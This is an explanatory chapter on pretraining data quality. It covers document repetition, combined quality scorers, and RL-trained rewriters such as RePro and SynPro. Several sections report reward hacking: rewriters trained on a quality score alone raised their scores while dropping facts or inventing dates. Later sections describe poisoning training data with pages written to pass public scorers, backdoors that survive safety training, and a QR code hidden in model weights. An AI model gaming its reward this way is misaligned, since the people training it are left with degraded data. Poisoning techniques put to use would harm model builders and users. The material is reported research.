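A builder can use the quality score to decide how many copies of a document to include, not just whether to keep it. Fang and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the DCLM corpus, ranked the remaining documents, and assigned each a number of copies. A greedy rule gives every document above a threshold the same number, while a linear rule gives the best documents the most copies and lower-ranked ones gradually fewer, which leaves room for more distinct text.

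They first selected 138 billion tokens from the full 3.8 trillion. They ranked each document twice, by the classifier and by how many near-copies it originally had, and used the worse rank. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on one copy of each of the best documents scored 46.1 out of 100, compared with 44.4 for a uniform sample. The linear rule, which allowed up to four copies of a document, gave 46.0. Using four copies of every top document gave only 44.6, so heavy repetition brought almost no benefit while plenty of good text was available.

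They then limited the distinct text, so filling the same budget meant using each document about three times. The linear rule, now with up to five copies and ranking by the classifier alone, scored 41.2. Using all documents equally often scored 40.4, and so did using the best ones five times each and dropping the rest. The 0.8-point lead is small and comes from single runs, but it agrees with the Olmo team's finding on repeating the best pages.

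### Combining scorers into graded bands

Averaging two scorers with independent errors halves the variance of the error. In the normal example, this raises the average value of the top 10 percent from 1.24 to 1.43. Taking the higher of the two scores raises it to only roughly 1.3, because a page gets in if either scorer overrates it. Builders may still prefer the higher score if the scorers detect different kinds of good text, since averaging penalizes a page that only one of them rates highly.

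For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues scored documents with the DCLM classifier and two raters of educational value, which were trained on labels from different teacher models. Each scorer sorted the documents into 20 equal groups, numbered 0 to 19, and each document kept the highest of its three numbers. The resulting top group would hold 5 percent of the documents if the scorers agreed completely, and 14.3 percent if their rankings were unrelated. It holds 12.6 percent of the tokens, which suggests that the three don't agree much about the best pages.

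The DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers disagree in the same way. In one crawl, at least one of them rated 11.4 million documents highly. Both gave high ratings to only 10.1 percent of those documents, while the DCLM classifier alone rated 54.4 percent highly and the FineWeb-Edu classifier alone 35.4 percent.

Su and colleagues then tested each group by training an existing 8-billion-parameter model on 50 billion more tokens, after its first 900 billion. The group under test made up 34 percent of the new text. They used the results to guide the division into five bands.

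| Band | Groups | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 553 | 12.6% |
| Medium-high | 18 | 504 | 11.5% |
| Medium | 12–17 | 2,023 | 46.2% |
| Medium-low | 7–11 | 894 | 20.4% |
| Low | 0–6 | 402 | 9.2% |

Group 19 was far better than the rest, while groups 12 to 18 barely differed. The combined score therefore identifies the excellent top group and a weak bottom, but does little to distinguish quality within the large middle. Someone building a dataset who needs more data than group 19 provides loses little by adding all of groups 12 to 18.

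In a separate comparison, Su and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models for 1 trillion tokens on the text that each scorer rated highly. The combination labelled 25 percent of tokens as high quality, while its members each labelled 9 to 14 percent. Its model averaged 59.4 on ten tasks, compared with 58.0 to 58.4 for theirs. Social IQa, which offers three answers per question, distorts those averages. The models for the DCLM classifier and one of the raters scored about 34 percent on it, close to guessing, while the others scored about 46. Without that task, the DCLM classifier's model comes out slightly ahead of the combination's, 60.9 to 60.5. The benefit of the combination is therefore more than twice as much text at about the same quality, which matters most in long training runs.

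Su and colleagues used the bands in a 15-trillion-token run. For the first 9 trillion tokens, the web text came from the top three bands, and for the last 6 trillion it came only from the highest. The model averaged 64.7 on ten tasks, against 64.2 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on the same number of tokens. It scored 5 points higher than Llama on MMLU. The mixture also included machine-rewritten pages, so the gains can't be attributed to the bands alone.

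Saving the highest-quality band of text for the end of training may not have helped much either. In a smaller test, Fang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on a mixture with 20 percent DCLM text. The model that saw this text throughout training and the one that saw it only at the end both scored 41.6. With 10 percent, spreading the text throughout training did slightly better, 41.3 to 41.0.

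## Training a rewriter to raise the score

A rewriter is a language model that rephrases existing documents into new training text. Builders use one to improve weak pages when they run short of good ones. They can also train the rewriter with a quality score as its reward, which optimizes text for the score more strongly than filtering does.

A filter can only choose among existing pages, and a strict one concentrates the scoring errors already in the pool. People wrote most of those pages for readers, so the wording that earns a high score usually comes with useful content. A page that says "for example" normally goes on to give an example. A rewriter can learn to produce the wording alone. During training it tries many phrasings, and the software makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, so it will probably find any easy way to raise the score. The resulting text can be unlike anything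 in the scorer's training data, and nobody has checked what the scores mean for such text, so rewriting can create new scoring errors.

### RePro's four rewards

Yu and Xiong trained a rewriter to raise DataMan scores. Their method, RePro, recycles web pages that a filter would mostly discard. They started with a small instruction-following model, either OLMo2-1B-Instruct or Qwen3-4B, and told it to paraphrase each page in clear English, delete menus and advertisements, keep everything relevant and add nothing. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn more reward. The training set was 41,000 pages that DataMan had rated below 5, since a page with the top score can't improve.

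Each rewritten page earns a quality reward and up to three faithfulness rewards:

- Quality: DataMan's Overall Score for the new page minus its score for the original
- Meaning: 1 if the two pages have a BERTScore of at least 0.65 (BERTScore compares the words of two texts through their embeddings)
- Layout: 1 if another language model judges that the formatting, such as lists and code blocks, is the same
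- Length: 1 if the new page is at most 1.25 times as long as the original

The quality reward has a weight of 3 and the others have a weight of 1:

reward = 3 × (new score − old score) + meaning + layout + length

The rewriter makes eight attempts at each page. The software subtracts the average of the eight rewards from each reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the eight. Training makes attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. The table shows eight invented attempts at a page with a DataMan score of 3.

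| Attempt | New score | Meaning | Layout | Length | Reward | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughly tidied page | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | +2.0 |
| Lightly tidied page | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | +0.5 |
| Long, polished essay on the same subject | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | +0.5 |
| Tidied page, list turned into paragraphs | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Tidied page with long explanations | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
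| Tidied page with explanations and new headings | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −0.5 |
| Exact copy | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1.0 |
| Copy with new headings | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1.5 |

The first attempt gets a reward of 3 × (5 − 3) + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9. The eight rewards average 5 and have a standard deviation of 2, so the first attempt's adjusted reward is (9 − 5) / 2 = 2.

The essay fails every faithfulness test but gets the same reward as the lightly tidied page, because one DataMan point is worth as much as all three faithfulness rewards together. So the formula discourages drift but doesn't rule it out. *Optimsyn* (2026), by contrast, trains a model to write guidelines for generating question-and-answer pairs, and rewards a pair's measured influence on a target model only if the pair passes checks on format, triviality and safety. A pair that fails gets a penalty, however high its influence.

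RePro's length test also sets only an upper limit. A summary that leaves out half the page passes it, so the meaning test has to catch missing content.

### Score gains with and without faithfulness

After using DataMan's scores to train the rewriter, Yu and Xiong had it rephrase their whole 72-billion-token pool. They ranked the results with the DCLM classifier rather than DataMan, kept the best 7.2 billion tokens, and mixed them with the best 7.2 billion tokens of original text.

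The table gives the average score on 22 tasks, where 1 is perfect. For the largest model, both the pool and the amount of selected text were doubled. WRAP prompts a 7-billion-parameter model to paraphrase pages in the style of Wikipedia. ReWire prompts a 70-billion-parameter model to reason about each page and then improve it.

| Training text | 400 million parameters | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
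|---|---|---|---|
| Best original pages only | 0.190 | 0.286 | 0.354 |
| With WRAP's rewrites | 0.195 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| With ReWire's rewrites | 0.201 | 0.290 | 0.356 |
| With RePro's rewrites (1-billion-parameter rewriter) | 0.217 | 0.297 | 0.367 |
| With RePro's rewrites (4-billion-parameter rewriter) | 0.217 | 0.299 | 0.363 |

The smaller RePro rewriter did better than a model 70 times its size. Training it and rewriting the pool took 727 H100 hours, compared with 63,360 for ReWire. Most of the benefit came from rewriting weak pages, since the smallest model kept 77 percent of its gain when Yu and Xiong used only rewrites of pages that the DCLM classifier had rejected. The relative gain over original text shrank from 14.5 percent at 400 million parameters to 3.7 percent at 2.8 billion, but rose to 4.7 percent when they trained the largest model 50 percent longer.

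The faithfulness rewards were essential. With the 4-billion-parameter rewriter and the smallest test model, the results were:

| How Yu and Xiong prepared the rewriter | Score |
|---|---|
| No rewritten text | 0.190 |
| Instructions only, no training | 0.198 |
| Training on DataMan's score alone | 0.195 |
| Training on all four rewards | 0.217 |

Training the rewriter on DataMan's score alone produced slightly worse text than leaving it untrained. The score rose quickly while the rewards for meaning, layout and length fell. This is reward hacking, in which a score rises without an improvement in what it is meant to measure. Yu and Xiong ran each rewriter only once, so the 0.004 gap between the trained and untrained versions is uncertain, but the higher score clearly brought no benefit.

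With all four rewards, the rewriter improved on DataMan's score, meaning and layout together, and length stayed within bounds. DataMan gave a 5 to 60 percent of its pages, compared with 20 percent of the originals and 25 percent of the untrained rewriter's pages. Each faithfulness reward prevented a particular fault. Without the meaning reward, average BERTScore fell from 0.75 to 0.56. Without the layout reward, the rewriter put too many pages into Markdown, a simple format for headings and lists. Without the length reward, its pages became much longer.

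### Changing the reward

Yu and Xiong also tried two other quality rewards. When they used the DCLM classifier's score, the reward quickly reached a high level and stayed there. The rewriter had learned an academic tone that the classifier scored highly.

Their other alternative was influence, the effect of training on a text, which they measured on a partly trained 400-million-parameter model with FLAN's instructions as the reference task. The reward stayed low and eventually dropped to zero because the rewriter had stopped changing the pages. They suspect that influence is too fine-grained a signal to learn from. If they kept the faithfulness rewards in this experiment, copying would also have been a sensible strategy, because a copy passes every faithfulness test even though it gains nothing on quality.

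The DCLM classifier had easily beaten DataMan at selecting pages from the same pool, and DataMan had barely beaten random choice. A weak selector can therefore be a useful reward where a strong one fails. DataMan's tied scores may partly explain this. Ties make strict filtering harder, but a reward only has to show whether the new version is better than the old one, and four fifths of the original pages had room to improve. The DCLM classifier, by contrast, works on single words and pairs of neighboring words, which a rewriter can change without improving the content.

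The evidence against using the DCLM classifier as a reward is thin, though. It consists of a training curve and an example page, and no models were trained on the rewritten text. DataMan's score was also a poor reward by itself.

Yu and Xiong preferred DataMan partly because they expected a score based on several written criteria to be harder to exploit. But RePro's reward uses only the Overall Score, and rewards with several criteria can also fail. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a model trained to write stories against a list of criteria became more repetitive, and its repetition score rose from 11.5 to 13.6. Some models trained on their own assessments also inserted stray foreign-language tokens into their stories.

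### What happened to a page about Gallipoli

One page in RePro's case studies lists five facts about Gallipoli, the Turkish peninsula that Allied forces attacked in 1915. One gives the number of deaths for each of five nationalities.

The rewriter trained on the DCLM classifier's score described the page instead of restating it. Its version begins, "The text outlines five significant facts regarding Gallipoli." It mentions a detailed account of the casualties but omits the numbers and even the year. Yu and Xiong call this tone academic, but phrases such as "Overall, the text serves as a concise summary" also sound like a chatbot. That would fit the classifier's training, since half of its positive examples were machine-written instructions and responses.

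The rewriter trained without faithfulness rewards turned the list into a four-paragraph essay. Much of the added history is correct, but the essay dates the start of the operation to May 19, 1915. The naval attack began on February 19 and the landings on April 25. DataMan's criteria don't cover truth, so an invented date won't necessarily lower the score.

RePro's version keeps all the death figures but isn't completely faithful. It adds "Despite initial advances", which has no basis in the original, and turns deaths into "casualties", a word that normally includes the wounded. It also replaces the bulleted list with separate sentences. Yu and Xiong say RePro strictly keeps the structure, but their instructions to the layout judge give this kind of change as an example of failure.

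In a broader check on 30,000 pages, RePro's versions kept about 95 percent of the original key points. The check covers omissions and contradictions, so it can miss details the rewriter added. It would have missed the false start date, because the original gives only the year.

BERTScore can miss such errors too. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) compared several similarity measures with detailed checks of documents that language models had edited. On the harder cases, BERTScore's correlation with the detailed checks was 0.28, the lowest of any method. The paper attributes this partly to BERTScore's limit of 512 tokens. RePro's input pages can have up to 2,048 tokens, so if its version of BERTScore has the same limit, the meaning reward leaves out most of a long page.

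### A second scorer is weak proof

RePro's rewrites also scored higher on the DCLM classifier, which played no part in RePro's reward. The cut-off for the top tenth of pages rose from about 0.018 for the originals to over 0.2 for the rewrites, while the best rival method reached only about 0.03. Yu and Xiong argue that these gains can't come from overfitting to DataMan.

The higher DCLM scores suggest that RePro did more than exploit a quirk of DataMan, but both scorers could share a bias, such as one toward explanatory prose. In one example, a job candidate explains a calculation with binary numbers in a hasty sentence beginning "i THINK". RePro's version gives the same answer in complete sentences, and the page moves from the 5th percentile of DCLM scores to the 98th. The new version is clearer and less cluttered, so it deserves some of that rise, but probably not all of it. The Gallipoli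 example also shows that a rewriter can learn to raise DCLM scores while deleting most of the facts.

*It's All Training* (2026) uses a second scorer in the same way. A propella-1 model rated SYNTH, a machine-written corpus, highest in educational value of the corpora it scored. To check that this didn't just reflect a preference for encyclopedic style, the paper scored 100 documents from each of six corpora with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. SYNTH came first again. But the FineWeb-Edu classifier was a poor choice for this check, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had shown that it gives higher scores to pages rewritten in Wikipedia style.

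SYNTH did badly as training data in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026). A 1.2-billion-parameter model averaged 10.0 on 12 tasks when trained on SYNTH, 11.8 when trained on FineWeb pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier had rated 4 or 5, and 13.8 when trained on the DCLM corpus. The test may be unfair to SYNTH, which has its own training recipe, but the two scorers' agreement didn't predict the result.

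Niklaus and colleagues also tested rewriting styles. They mixed the text rewritten in each style with an equal amount of the highly rated FineWeb pages it came from.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems | 15.3 |
| Tables, each with a question and answer | 14.8 |
| Lists of frequently asked questions | 14.5 |
| Tutorials | 14.3 |
| DCLM corpus, not rewritten | 13.8 |
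| Wikipedia-style text | 13.1 |
| Highly rated FineWeb pages, not rewritten | 11.8 |

Rewriting FineWeb pages in a Wikipedia style improved on the originals, but all four structured formats did better. A rewriter trained to raise an educational score might never learn to use those formats. Buteau reports in *synthetic data needs recipes not bigger generators*, a summary of this research, that rewriting pages into some of the formats that train the best models lowers the pages' quality scores.

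Rewriting can still make low-scoring pages much more useful. *From Data to Device* (2026) used Qwen3-8B to rewrite 84 billion tokens of German web text with low educational scores in the style of textbooks, children's textbooks or blogs. A model trained only on the rewritten text did about as well as models trained on original pages with higher scores, and clearly better than one trained on low-quality pages. Some of the improvement may come from knowledge the rewriter added, rather than from better presentation.

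### SynPro adds influence to DataMan's score

In a later paper, Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, used influence again, this time together with DataMan's score. Their new method, SynPro, is for builders with far too little text. In the main tests, they had a tenth of the recommended amount for each model size. SynPro rephrases each document and also reformats it, for example as a question and answer. The reward is:

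reward = DataMan score + faithfulness + 3 × influence

Faithfulness is scored as either 1 or 0. Rephrased text scores 1 only if it passes all three of RePro's tests. Reformatting changes the layout on purpose, so a small judge model decides instead whether reformatted text is faithful to its source.

SynPro measures influence in the opposite direction from MATES. It briefly trains the current model on the reference task, FLAN, and sees how much the loss falls on the new document x:

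influence(x) = L(M, x) − L(M′, x)

L is the loss, M is the current model and M′ is the model after training on FLAN. If the loss on a document falls from 2.9 to 2.6, its influence is 0.3, which adds 0.9 to the reward. For small training steps, both directions give about the same result, because each depends on how far the document and the reference task push the model's parameters the same way. The reversed version needs much less compute because one update on FLAN is enough to score every attempt.

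The model trains until its loss on FLAN stops improving. The software then retrains the rewriter to suit the model's current state, adds fresh rewritten text and resumes training. This took three rounds. The table gives average accuracy on nine tasks, in percent. The last row shows a model trained on new web text throughout, with the same total number of tokens as SynPro.

| Training text | 400 million parameters | 1.1 billion | 2 billion |
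|---|---|---|---|
| Original text, repeated | 46.7 | 51.7 | 54.5 |
| Original text with RePro | 47.9 | 53.2 | – |
| Original text with SynPro | 50.3 | 55.8 | 58.6 |
| New web text | 51.2 | 55.6 | 57.8 |

SynPro clearly beat repetition. The 1.1-billion-parameter model also predicted three held-out text collections better, and its accuracy on LAMBADA rose from 35.8 to 40.1 percent, so the improvement isn't limited to question-and-answer tests.

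The comparison with new web text is less certain. SynPro's lead at the two larger model sizes depends heavily on CommonsenseQA, which Yu and Xiong left out of their RePro tests because its results were unstable. Without that task, new web text scores higher at 1.1 billion parameters, 57.5 to 57.1, and SynPro's lead at 2 billion shrinks to 0.2 points.

They also removed each reward in turn, using the smallest model:

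| Version of SynPro | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three rewards | 50.3 |
| Without influence | 49.1 |
| Without faithfulness | 48.5 |
| Rewriter with instructions but no training | 48.5 |
| Without DataMan | 47.9 |

Removing DataMan's score from the reward hurt results the most. Removing faithfulness left the trained rewriter no better than an untrained one, much as in the RePro experiment. Yet training with the full reward raised DataMan's average rating only slightly, from 4.10 for the untrained rewriter's pages to 4.26. The original pages averaged 3.28. The size of a rise in DataMan's score is therefore a poor measure of how much better the text is for training.

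Influence rose steadily during SynPro's training, whereas in RePro it had dropped to zero. DataMan's score may have kept the rewriter from simply copying, and reformatting gave it more ways to make a page useful. A risk is that text could earn influence just by looking like FLAN's instructions. The averages don't suggest this was the main effect, since rephrased pages, which keep their original layout, had slightly more influence than reformatted ones (0.32 versus 0.29).

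In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) made influence work as a reward without a quality score. They calculated each text's effect through the actual training process, and found that simpler approximations of influence failed in their experiments. As a test, they trained a rewriter to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that training GPT-2 on the paraphrases would put a QR code in its parameters. The pattern of increases and decreases in a small block of parameters formed the code.

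### Pages written to pass the filter

People outside a project can also revise their drafts to score higher, since DataMan and the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers are public. This doesn't require reinforcement learning. In the Wikipedia-style test, giving an ordinary language model a single set of instructions was enough to raise pages' scores above the FineWeb-Edu threshold.

Someone with an agenda could do the same. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz cite research in which a backdoor, a hidden behavior planted through training data, survived later training meant to make the model safe to use. To enter a corpus, a page must get past the crawler, hand-written rules and deduplication as well as the quality scorer. But a high score can multiply the effect of a page that gets through, because a pipeline like Olmo 3's may repeat a top-tier page so that the model trains on it up to seven times.

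Most pages that score well probably weren't written to fool the scorers. Website owners have long written to rank well in search engines, and many now use chatbots. If the DCLM classifier gives higher scores to chatbot-style writing, it may overrate more of the web over time.

Keeping a scorer secret would make deliberate manipulation harder, but open projects publish their scorers so that others can check and reproduce their work. A secret scorer may also reward the same kinds of text as a public one if the two were trained with similar teachers or examples.

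### Checking rewritten text

The easiest check is to score the rewritten texts with a scorer that the rewriter never trained against, ideally one that measures something different from the reward. SynPro's faithfulness judge accepted 96 percent of the reformatted texts, compared with 35 percent for the untrained rewriter, but the same judge had supplied the reward. Yu and Xiong also used a separate program to compare the names of people, places and organizations in the new text with those in the source. By that measure, 76 percent of SynPro's texts scored above 80 percent, compared with 62 percent for the untrained rewriter. The improvement was real but much smaller than the judge's figures suggest.

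No scorer can replace training a model on the text. *DataPrep-Bench* (2026), which compares quality measures with the performance of models trained on machine-prepared data, warns that a measure can be right on average but wrong for a particular subject and model. Small training runs avoid this problem if the difference being measured is large enough. Niklaus and colleagues trained 72 models to see how much chance affected their results. The standard deviation was between 0.16 and 0.49 points, while adding tables raised scores by about 5 points. Detecting a half-point difference between two rewriters would require repeated runs.

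Builders should also test text from several stages of the rewriter's training, because an earlier version may write better than the final one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes models trained for counseling and creative writing whose reward scores kept rising after the quality of their responses had begun to fall.

People can catch faults that automatic checks miss, especially when they compare each new page with the original. They also need to read many pages together. Niklaus and colleagues examined 1,000 math problems from each of two rewriters, Qwen3 and SmolLM2. Qwen3 followed the required format every time, while only 68 percent of SmolLM2's problems had complete solutions. But 115 of Qwen3's texts began with identical wording, whereas SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. A reader judging the texts one at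 a time would probably miss the repetition and prefer Qwen3's, yet models trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to variety, although SmolLM2's own training had also included rewriting.

Even careful readers can't see everything a text will teach a model. For example, the sample paraphrase Thrush and colleagues print from their QR-code experiment looks like the opening of an ordinary biography.
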